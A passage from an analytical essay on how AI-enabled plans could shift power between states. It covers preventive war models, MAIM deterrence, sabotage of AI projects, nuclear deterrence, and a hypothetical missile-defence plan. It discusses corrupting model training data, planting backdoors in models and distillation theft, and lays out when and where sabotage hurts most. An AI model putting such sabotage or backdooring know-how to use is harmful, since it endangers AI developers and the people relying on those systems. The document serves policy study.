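But a rival can add up the steps. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Extending Powell's calculation to a whole plan helps to explain this. The most the leader can offer its rival for staying peaceful is everything in dispute until the plan is finished. Let $\beta$ be the value today of a benefit worth 1 at the end of the plan, and let $\Delta$ now be the total shift. Even that offer is too small if

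$$\beta(p + \Delta) > p + \frac{d}{1-d}$$

If the rival discounts the future by 5% a year, $\beta$ is about 0.97 for a 35-week plan. The left side is then 0.77 and the right side 0.55, so the rival attacks at some point, although no single step would have provoked an attack. For the left side to fall to 0.55, the leader would have to stretch the plan over nearly eight years and let its rival have everything in dispute in the meantime. The stronger state in Fearon's model can slow down as much as it needs to, but a leader can't do that while also trying to stay ahead in a race.

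The steps of the missile-defence plan are also very unequal in effect. Neither a design nor a warehouse full of interceptors protects anyone, so almost all of the 50-point shift comes with deployment. The rival's chances in a war barely change until then, so it loses little by waiting and can watch the earlier steps to find out whether it needs to attack. With a threshold of 25 points, it should attack if it thinks the chance of a nationwide shield is above 50%. In the earlier example, the rival put that chance at 14% after the first interceptor test and at 73% when work on the factory began. It would therefore hold back after the test and attack during the 14 weeks between the start of work on the factory and the end of the plan. Low-risk sabotage would be worthwhile on much weaker suspicion.

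The software-repair plan causes no comparable shift. The flaw finder gives the coalition a temporary advantage in hacking, which shrinks as the repairs spread. A patient rival can tolerate a few months of disadvantage unless it fears the coalition will use them to do lasting harm.

Rivals may not have to attack if they can see everything. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied states that choose whether to build up their power, and found that peace prevails when the choice is fully visible. The state knows that its adversary would attack before the build-up made it stronger, so it doesn't start. War becomes possible when a state might be able to finish building up in secret, because its adversary may then attack without conclusive evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, uses Iran as an example. Iran insists that its nuclear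 programme is peaceful, but it would say the same if it wanted a bomb.

If this applies to the missile-defence plan, the leader would give up in advance under perfect visibility, so there would be no war and no shield. Partial visibility is more dangerous, and the plan is only partly visible, because the early design work is hidden but anyone with a satellite can find the factory.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

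Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) used similar reasoning when they introduced MAIM, the form of deterrence that Arnold criticises, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power can accept a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeds and would endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI. A state that expects others to sabotage its bid has little reason to make one. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and they think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China.

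They propose that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Their example has five rungs:

| Rung | Examples they give | What it might mean for the missile-defence plan |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Finding out how well the tracking model works |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, degrading its training, making chips fail more often | Corrupting the radar recordings used in training |
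| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking data centres or their power plants | Wiping the design files |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Bombing the interceptor factory |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening things unrelated to AI | Threatening a blockade |

Theft counts as sabotage here even though it destroys nothing, presumably because it narrows the gap between the two sides. A rival that can copy quickly therefore has less need to escalate.

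Hendrycks and colleagues think covert sabotage would be easy to conceal, because training a large model is unpredictable even without interference. If a model disappoints, the cause might be bad luck or a foreign agent. For a plan made of reviewed tasks, the check after each step offers some protection. If someone has corrupted the tracking model's training data, the reviewers have three weeks to notice that the model mistakes decoys for warheads. But a skilled saboteur would try to produce a fault that the tests don't reveal. This would be especially harmful in the software-repair plan, where rolling out a corrupted repair tool could add new weaknesses to the software of hospitals and power grids.

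The missile-defence plan comes close to what MAIM is meant to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield that removes an adversary's ability to strike back among the "superweapons" that advanced AI might make possible. They also cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They want states to make a similar agreement not to fortify AI projects, which would require a leader to keep its own plan easy to stop.

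### Red lines for a plan in slices

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Whoever is ahead can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A sequence of bounded tasks already divides progress into small steps, even if its owner doesn't intend this as a tactic.

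Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, the "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human involvement. David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks a recursion might finish within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified exactly what would get one shot down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

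A recursion would be hard to identify from outside, as suggested by the mixed reports about how much AI is speeding up Google DeepMind's research. If the red line is full autonomy, a laboratory can get very close to it without an obvious moment for rivals to act.

The missile-defence plan might never cross this line, since people order every task. But it has physical milestones that AI research lacks. A rival could announce that it will tolerate interceptor tests but not a factory that can make thousands of them a year. Such a red line is clear and fairly easy to monitor. It would also leave the leader free to finish three of its five tasks.

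In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small advances, unevenly across fields, with many of them taking years of work to turn into real power. Mazarr finds this reassuring because no single moment would give one side absolute dominance or give the other a reason to start a war. Krainin's result suggests a limit to this argument, because a rival can foresee where many small advances will lead. In the example above, a deal remained possible when the shift took eight years, but 35 weeks was far too fast. Gradual progress is therefore reassuring if AI shifts power over many years, but much less so if the shift takes months.

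### What an attack destroys

Another objection is that sabotage may achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. It might also spread the work across many sites or put it underground.

MAIM's defenders think this underestimates how exposed AI development is. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the buried site during construction. Delaney adds that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model, or merely claim to have done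 so, and leave its owner afraid to use the model for anything important.

A sequence of tasks is harder to set back than a training run, because the finished results survive. If a rival bombs the interceptor factory, the leader still has the design, the tracking model and the test data, provided it has kept copies somewhere safe. It loses only the time spent on the factory, which is at most seven weeks in the 35-week plan, including review, but may be nearly two years if the factory takes two years to build. The rival therefore does most damage by attacking slow physical steps just before they are finished. Stealing or deleting files early in the plan is easier but delays the leader much less.

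### Escalation

An attack on a rival's AI project could lead to a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might consider the risk of nuclear war worse than the risk of American dominance. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

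Powell's model shows what could make such a stand-off unstable. Suppose that attacking first adds $f$ to a state's chance of winning, and that being attacked first lowers it by $f$. No settlement is safe from a surprise attack if

$$2f(1-d) > d$$

With $d = 0.2$, this holds when $f$ is above 12.5 percentage points. Two equally strong states would meet this condition if whichever attacked first had more than a 62.5% chance of winning. MAIM may create this kind of advantage if both sides' AI depends on a few exposed data centres and losing them would cripple a side's ability to respond.

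Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence makes escalation likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Agreed rungs on the escalation ladder would give both sides a chance to stop earlier, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities to limit casualties. I find the first part of this reply convincing, since the fear of losing power exists without any doctrine. But it doesn't follow that announcing a readiness to attack makes things calmer. That depends on whether governments would stop on the lower rungs, which nobody has tested between nuclear powers.

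### Threats that rivals may not believe

MAIM also depends on the leader taking the threat seriously. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as normal and launching missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might assume China was bluffing. A leader could also try to deter an attack by committing to massive retaliation.

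Even a believable threat may not be enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives in loses its project, which is also what would happen if its rival attacked. Suppose the plan is worth $V$ to the leader, finishing it will cost another $K$, and a rival will stop it with probability $s$, doing additional harm $h$. The leader carries on if

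$$(1-s)V > K + sh$$

If the plan is worth 100 and the chance of being stopped is 90%, the leader carries on as long as $K + 0.9h$ is below 10. A threat that puts only the project at risk ($h = 0$) therefore fails to deter a leader whose cost of finishing, $K$, is below 10. Such a threat becomes more likely to fail with every completed task, because $K$ shrinks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to stop a project. It can push the leader towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, which raises $K$. They also doubt that credibility is such a problem. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare cyberattacks against them, because this is already their job. Sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who did it. And a state that begins with small attacks shows that it is serious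 without bombing anything.

Threats to take the less escalatory steps are therefore believable, but those steps would probably delay a leader with good backups only briefly. A nuclear-armed rival would be most hesitant to carry out the attacks that could delay the missile-defence plan for a year or more.

Delaney estimates the odds that the whole mechanism works, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will act if so, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if China acts. The product is about 25%, which he treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he had already defined "acting" as causing a delay of that length, so his estimates imply a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the delay happens and the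 United States backs down. These are one researcher's rough judgements, but the difference matters to the leading country, which could lose six months to an attack without backing down.

### When the leader is the attacker

The leader may have as much reason to attack as its rivals. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines how AGI might lead states into preventive war. It identifies four variables (quoted in the newsletter Import AI) that leaders would consider: the shift in power they expect, how well the various ways of preventing it would work, what they would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that these changes will come fast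 and give whoever develops AGI first a lasting advantage.

Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Powell's model offers a possible explanation. A state that alone has AGI will lose its advantage when its rival catches up, so it has the same motive for attacking as any other declining power. It also knows what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, and it may have better weapons. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, even though some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening war while the monopoly lasted. One case proves little, but it is consistent with the finding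 that such wars are unlikely.

In the missile-defence plan, the leader would be most tempted to attack just after deploying its shield. It would be safe from retaliation only until its rival finished a shield of its own, and bombing the rival's factory would extend that period. The shield reduces what the leader would lose by attacking, which lowers $d$ and therefore the shift in power needed to justify war. The plan could then be decisive even if the rival would otherwise have undone it by copying the shield, but only because the leader went to war. Rivals can foresee this, so they have more reason to attack before the shield works.

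American policy analysts have begun to consider their own country as the attacker. In August 2026, the think tank CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Because these phases may blur together, officials might disagree about which one they are in, and an exercise could reveal such disagreement before they had to decide whether to attack.

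Preparing for an attack can alarm people. The OECD's AI-generated notice *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* described the CNAS report as suggesting strikes, although the recommendation in the report's summary is only to hold an exercise. A Chinese official who read only the notice would overestimate how close Washington was to attacking.

### How much time past attacks bought

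Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedents, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet begun operating. The reactor never ran, but Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq had not built a bomb by the Gulf War ten years later, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed one or brought it closer.

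Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. It also made the plant's instruments show normal readings, so the operators struggled to find the cause. American officials reportedly estimated that it set back Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter because Iran soon replaced the machines.

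After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Even after such a visible attack, the attackers couldn't be sure how much time they had gained.

In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf, which makes it harder to argue that no state would attack a data centre. But these were commercial facilities outside the United States, and the attacks provide little evidence of how long a state could delay a protected AI project. They also don't show that China or the United States would strike the other's territory.

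A delay of a few months to two years did not end Iran's nuclear programme, which had been going for decades. The same delay would matter far more to a plan that takes 35 weeks. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by a year, a rival that was behind can finish first. A delay longer than the leader's head start is enough to stop the plan from being decisive, even if the attack doesn't destroy it.

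### Exposure over many steps

Each additional step gives rivals another opportunity. If every step has a probability $q$ of a disruption that ends the plan, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With a 5% risk per step, a plan has a 77% chance of surviving five steps and a 60% chance of surviving ten. To have a 90% chance of finishing five steps, the leader must keep the risk per step to about 2%. If three rivals each pose an independent 5% risk at every step, the chance of finishing five steps falls from 77% to 46%.

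These figures assume that the steps are independent, but the same rival makes the decision each time, so surviving one step is evidence that the plan will survive the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will never attack and a 50% chance that it is a dangerous kind, with a 10% chance of stopping the plan at each step. The average risk at the first step is still 5%, but the chance of surviving ten steps is 67% instead of 60%. After five steps without an attack, the chance that the rival is the dangerous kind would fall from 50% to 37%.

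That inference can badly mislead the leader of the missile-defence plan. A rival has good reason to leave the early steps alone and attack the factory, so four steps without an attack may only mean that the rival is waiting. Suppose the risks at the five steps are 1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 10%. The plan still has a 77% chance of surviving all five, but most failures now come after the leader has paid for nearly everything.

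Risk may also depend more on how long the plan lasts than on how many steps it has. If a 5% risk for each seven-week step comes from rivals who might attack in any week, splitting the same 35 weeks into ten shorter steps doesn't change the total risk. Reviews add risk because they make the plan longer. Without its 15 weeks of review, the plan would last 20 weeks and have an 86% chance of escaping attack instead of 77%, though reviews may offset some of this difference by catching covert sabotage. If faster AI does the work in an eighth of the time and the reviews take as long as before, the plan lasts 17.5 weeks and its chance of escaping attack rises to 88%.

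These figures also assume that a disruption makes the whole plan fail. If the leader only has to repeat the affected step, a 5% risk per step lengthens the 35-week plan by less than two weeks on average. The software-repair coalition is roughly in this position, since it can keep copies of its tools in many countries and repeat a failed trial. It can also tolerate a delay, as long as attackers don't get an equivalent flaw finder in the meantime. But even a repairable disruption can make the missile-defence plan fail if it lasts long enough for a rival to finish its own shield.

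## Building defences before the plan is finished

A rival can leave the plan alone and still make sure its result achieves little. Against a missile shield, it needs only a way to deliver a bomb that the shield won't stop, not a shield of its own. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear-armed states are very likely to find one, even against an opponent with AGI.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives AGI

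The argument starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army first, so a larger economy was a great military advantage. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but even the United States can't safely invade it. Economic growth driven by AGI wouldn't change that. Fearon compares older conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions, in which the side that cares more can keep raising the risk.

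AGI could undo this only by enabling either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of machines and programs would have to work as intended, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target.

Suppose the opponent has 100 launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 37%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance against each launcher, and would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident of that figure. An AGI could run simulations instead, but these would rest on assumptions about a war that has never happened, so its owner would struggle to tell whether their results were reliable.

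The opponent can also make the attacker's task harder. A commander who chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private is unpredictable until the order goes out. Decoys give the attacker more objects to sort through, and Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, thinks this sorting can become too complex for any computer. Cutting the launch controls off from outside networks, known as air-gapping, protects them from hackers. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

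A perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small bombs into its opponent's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Turning an AI's ideas for stopping these attacks into working defences would take time, which the other side could use to respond.

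Fearon accepts that an AGI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons would defeat most of these precautions. He also accepts that AGI might help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital. For conventional missile forces, he says the outcome could depend on whether the defender has enough time to adapt.

### How quickly an advantage would have to come

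The main argument against Fearon is that rivals may have too little time to respond. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a very advanced AI might give one country a decisive advantage. The country automates AI research slightly before the others, and its small lead grows rapidly because each improvement speeds up the next. It uses that lead to interfere with rival AI projects and to build up its economy, its industry and eventually its armed forces, perhaps with entirely new weapons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* compares this to fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade.

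This only works at certain speeds of progress. Rivals keep up if progress is too slow, so nobody gains a decisive advantage, but they may not notice until it is too late if progress is fast enough. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, but that China might still misjudge what it sees, since predicting the effects of a new technology is harder than spying on its development.

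Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons. In one of his examples, tiny drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers, but dozens of warheads might still be usable. He also distinguishes between being almost certain to win and being able to win with almost no losses. A state that was almost certain to win could still decide that a confrontation wasn't worth it.

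A blog essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, makes a stronger case against relying on deterrence. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time to build better deterrents, which is useless to a state that lacks the AI to build them quickly. Suppose a leader needs $F$ weeks to put a new weapon into service. Its rival recognises the threat in week $t$ and needs another $C$ weeks to prepare a counter. The rival is then exposed for

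$$t + C - F \text{ weeks}$$

If $F = 104$, $t = 26$ and $C = 78$, the counter is ready just in time. If AI makes the leader four times faster, $F$ falls to 26 and $t$ to 6.5. A rival without comparable AI still needs 78 weeks and is exposed for more than a year. A rival that is also four times faster needs 19.5 weeks and again finishes just in time.

The essay's conclusions therefore differ by country. China can probably protect its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will decline until it is vulnerable to political collapse. Small nuclear powers are in the most danger. Fearon thinks a state without AGI would still have many options. Smuggling, for example, requires no advanced technology. But a state that is far behind might not know which of its hiding places the leader's AI had already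 found.

The essay also points out that an attacker can combine a first strike with a shield. China has roughly 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, argues that a surviving 5% would be enough to deter most leaders. But if the attacker also had a shield with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance of stopping all 30 would be 74%, compared with about 0.2% for all 600.

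This is a serious challenge to Fearon, who mostly considers the two methods separately. Still, a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city would deter most governments, and bombs already hidden in the attacker's ports would raise that chance. Fearon's conclusion looks secure as long as the rival can adapt about as fast as the leader, but it is much less secure for a state with no advanced AI.

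A leader could also leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and win concessions through salami slicing, a series of small demands. The essay's example is American pressure over Taiwan, backed by overwhelming conventional forces. But nobody can reliably predict which demand will go too far. If the strategy worked, AGI could determine the outcome of a dispute over a particular territory even though nuclear deterrence still protected both countries from invasion.

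### Countering the shield, step by step

The five-step missile-defence plan gives its rivals several chances to prepare. The last column of this table is a rough judgement:

| Step | What a rival can learn | What it can start | Which costs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor design | How high and fast the interceptor flies, if it steals the drawings | Designing missiles that fly lower or change course | About even, since both sides are only designing |
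| Tracking model | What the model takes for a warhead, if it steals a copy | Adjusting decoys until they fool the copy | The counter, if the rival has a copy |
| Flight tests | How well the interceptor works and which targets it was tried against | Flying its own decoys on routine missile tests | The counter |
| Factory | How many interceptors the leader expects to have | Mass-producing decoys, or building more warheads | The counter for decoys, the step for warheads |
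| Deployment | Where the radars and interceptors are | Planning routes around them and attacks on the radars | The counter |

Designing a weapon usually costs far less than producing it, so a rival can start designing counters after the first interceptor test, when it thinks there is only a 14% chance of a nationwide shield. It can then wait to see whether the leader builds the factory before ordering the counters in large numbers.

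Decoys are cheap, but whether they are cheap enough depends on the tracking model. Suppose an interceptor costs \$1 million, a decoy costs \$50,000, and the leader fires two interceptors at every object it takes for a warhead. If the model mistakes a fraction $f$ of decoys for warheads, each decoy costs the leader an average of $2f$ million dollars. Decoys cost less than the interceptors they use up if

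$$2f \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 50{,}000, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad f > 2.5\%$$

The leader therefore needs a model that recognises at least 97.5% of decoys. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to \$100,000, recognising 75% would be enough. Better AI could make the shield more affordable, but a stolen copy of the model could cancel that benefit. Extra warheads are a worse bargain for the rival than decoys, because each one needs a place on a missile that costs far more than two interceptors.

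The leader could avoid the decoy problem by hitting missiles before they release anything. To do this over a large country, it would need interceptors in orbit, like those planned for Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, worked out how many it would take. An orbiting interceptor can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and the defender loses part of that time detecting the launch and deciding to fire. The distance it can cover is

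$$\text{speed} \times (\text{burn time} - \text{time before firing})$$

Russia's SS-18 missile burns for about 250 seconds. If the defender fires 45 seconds after launch, an interceptor moving at 4 kilometres per second can reach it from 820 kilometres away. If the rival built a missile that burned for only 100 seconds, the interceptor would have to be within 220 kilometres. The area each interceptor covers shrinks with the square of this distance, so the leader would need about 14 times as many satellites. The rival could also launch many missiles at once from a small area, where only a few satellites would be in range.

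Stein and colleagues estimate that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. Satellites at low altitudes last about five years, so over 20 years the replacements alone would cost around four times as much as the original system. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system like Golden Dome would cost about \$1.2 trillion over 20 years. Defense One (2026) reports that it would cost \$448 billion without the space interceptors, and that the head of the programme has ruled out producing the interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

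Even the complete system could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. The system's strategic effects are unclear because they depend on how an adversary perceives and responds to it, according to a CBO report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

### How the Soviet Union responded to Star Wars

The closest precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, often called Star Wars), the missile-defence research programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983. *Possible Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative* reported general agreement at the time that the Soviet Union would try to stop, circumvent, emulate and neutralise it.

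The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) estimated what this might cost, mostly for buying the weapons:

| Response | What it would buy | Cost in billions of 1982 roubles |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the shield | About 11,500 warheads on land-based missiles over ten years | 73 |
| Go around it | 320 bombers, tanker aircraft and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Attack its satellites | From 200 converted missiles to 1,200 interceptors, with radars | 3 to 25 |
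| Build a similar defence | 3,200 ground-based interceptors, with radars | 50 |

Attacking the satellites was the cheapest option because only a small fraction of them would be over the Soviet Union at any moment. On these figures, a warhead on a cruise missile cost about a third less than one on a ballistic missile. But cruise missiles are slow, and the bombers that carry them are easier to intercept and more expensive to operate.

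The CIA didn't assess whether any of these responses would work. It thought a limited response would have little effect on the Soviet economy, but a large one, combining countermeasures with new defences, would require unprecedented spending. Soviet officials said publicly that they could counter SDI quickly and cheaply, but the agency thought this probably understated the difficulty of anything beyond a limited response. Even if a countermeasure costs much less than the defence it is meant to defeat, it can still be a heavy burden for a country with a smaller economy.

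The Soviet Union began by imitating the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of a senior defence official. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and one for weapons in space. Most of the projects in them already existed, and the defence industry was using SDI to get more money. In May 1987 a mock-up of an orbiting laser weapon failed to reach orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

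That summer the government approved a set of countermeasures that relied mostly on proven technology. Engineers planned faster-burning engines, manoeuvring warheads, and missiles that would spin so that a laser couldn't keep heating the same spot. They also studied giving the SS-18 eight separate second stages, which would give the defence many targets early in the flight. A parallel programme covered anti-satellite weapons.

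The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures. They were contingency plans in case arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. According to Podvig, these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their own missiles. He found no evidence that the response to SDI substantially increased the burden of military spending. This is compatible with the CIA's warning, since the Soviet Union never attempted the large response that worried the agency. A few projects survived the Soviet collapse, including a gliding warhead that Russia tested in 2004 to counter newer American defences.

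SDI supports the idea that a counter can be cheap, but it is weaker evidence that a rival can have one ready in time. The Soviet government took more than four years from Reagan's speech to approve its countermeasures, and the Americans didn't plan to deploy anything before 1992. The CIA expected modified weapons to take three to five years and new ones nine to 12. A 35-week plan leaves only 21 weeks after the first interceptor test. The United States never deployed the space-based shield, so nobody found out whether the countermeasures would have worked.

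A rival facing such a fast plan would have to rely on weapons it already had or designs ready for production. If it also had advanced AI, it might shorten the CIA's timetable considerably. If its counter came late, the shield would work as intended until then.

### RAND's Rideout strategy

A government can prepare in this way without knowing which plan it will face. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that adversaries gain from AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It also aims to leave American leaders with as many options as possible.

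Frelinger and Mueller drew on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for example, gave each side less reason to fear a surprise attack, because some of its weapons would survive. A rival's preparations could similarly make the missile-defence plan less threatening. In the earlier example, the shield raised the leader's chance of winning a war by 50 percentage points, and a rival would attack to prevent any rise above 25 points. If decoys and cruise missiles reduced the shield's effect to 20 points, the rival would no longer need to attack the factory.

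The United States would also have to accept that others can do the same. If China withstood an American bid for dominance, the bid would fail even if the United States completed every step.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) gives some idea of what to prepare. It recommends that the American military use AI to take advantage of large numbers, deception and resistance to cyberattack. Cheap decoys would fit this advice. Mazarr also recommends resilience instead of threats of preventive war, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers.

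Some preparations would make everyone less safe. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could be stolen, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. A state might program its missiles in isolation and cut off all contact after launch so that an AGI couldn't take them over in flight, but then nobody could correct a mistake. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state might even threaten to release an engineered disease. A leader whose shield drove its rivals to such measures could end up in more danger than before it began building the shield. Decoys and air-gapped controls carry much less of this risk.

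Preparing is also harder when the threat is unfamiliar. The Soviet Union knew roughly what an American shield would look like, whereas a state preparing for AGI may have to guard against weapons nobody has thought of yet.

### When rivals' preparations do no harm

Rivals' preparations harm a plan if its success depends on rivals being unable to do something. The test for copying is slightly different. A state that only wants to protect its own cities can tolerate rivals copying its shield, but not rivals building decoys that get through it.

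Most preparations that rivals make in response to the software-repair plan help the coalition. A rival government worried about the flaw finder might disconnect its power stations from the internet and keep offline copies of hospital records. Both steps make large-scale damage less likely, which is what the coalition wants. The money spent on them isn't wasted even if the rival acts purely out of suspicion and the coalition never intended to attack anyone.

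Attackers can prepare as well. Before the rollout, a spy agency can use flaws it already knows about to install hidden access that the repairs won't remove. The coalition then has to search for intruders as well as fix programs, which makes the rollout slower and more expensive. Attackers might also give up on software flaws and trick hospital staff into handing over their passwords. Hospitals would still be in danger, but the coalition only set out to stop large-scale damage through software flaws, and its repairs would still do that.

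## Hiding, reordering or merging the steps

The leader can make some of these responses harder, without anyone else's agreement, by hiding steps in its plan, reordering them, or merging them so that the plan ends sooner. But a change that weakens one response often strengthens another, and several of the changes give people less chance to check the AI's work.

### Protecting the plan

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes a strategy he calls "protect and preempt", in which a state makes attacks on its AI so unlikely to succeed that rivals don't try. The state can intercept attackers, conceal its facilities, harden them, or spread the work over several sites so that no single loss is crippling. It could also strike first at the attacker's weapons, but this might start a major war.

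The state has to pay for most of this protection in advance, and one weak point can waste the money because attackers will target it. Protection also does little to deter attacks that take few resources and carry little risk. Suppose stopping the missile-defence plan is worth 100 to a rival. If the rival would give up 20 to bomb the factory, including losses from any retaliation, it needs more than a 20% chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. If it would give up only 0.1 to attempt a hack, it needs just over a 0.1% chance. Thicker walls might therefore deter a missile strike, but hackers will keep trying however good the leader's defences are.

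Resilience makes sabotage less effective but can make copying easier. If the leader keeps its design files at three sites, a rival can't set it back by wiping one of them, but the rival has three places to steal from. If each site has a 2% chance of a theft, the total risk rises from 2% to about 6%. Mueller notes that many resilience measures threaten nobody and take little away from a state's other defences. But he warns that a state can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. A second factory may alarm a rival that relies on being able to stop the shield, even though a factory can't attack anyone.

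### What the leader can hide

The leader can hide the design and the tracking model, but not the flight tests, the factory or the radars, so rivals can see the missile-defence plan during the last 21 of its 35 weeks. Secrecy therefore works much better against copying and racing than against an attack on the factory.

Guarding a model's weights isn't enough if outsiders can use the model. The six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The leader therefore has to guard the weights and also keep customers from using its flaw finder or tracking model.

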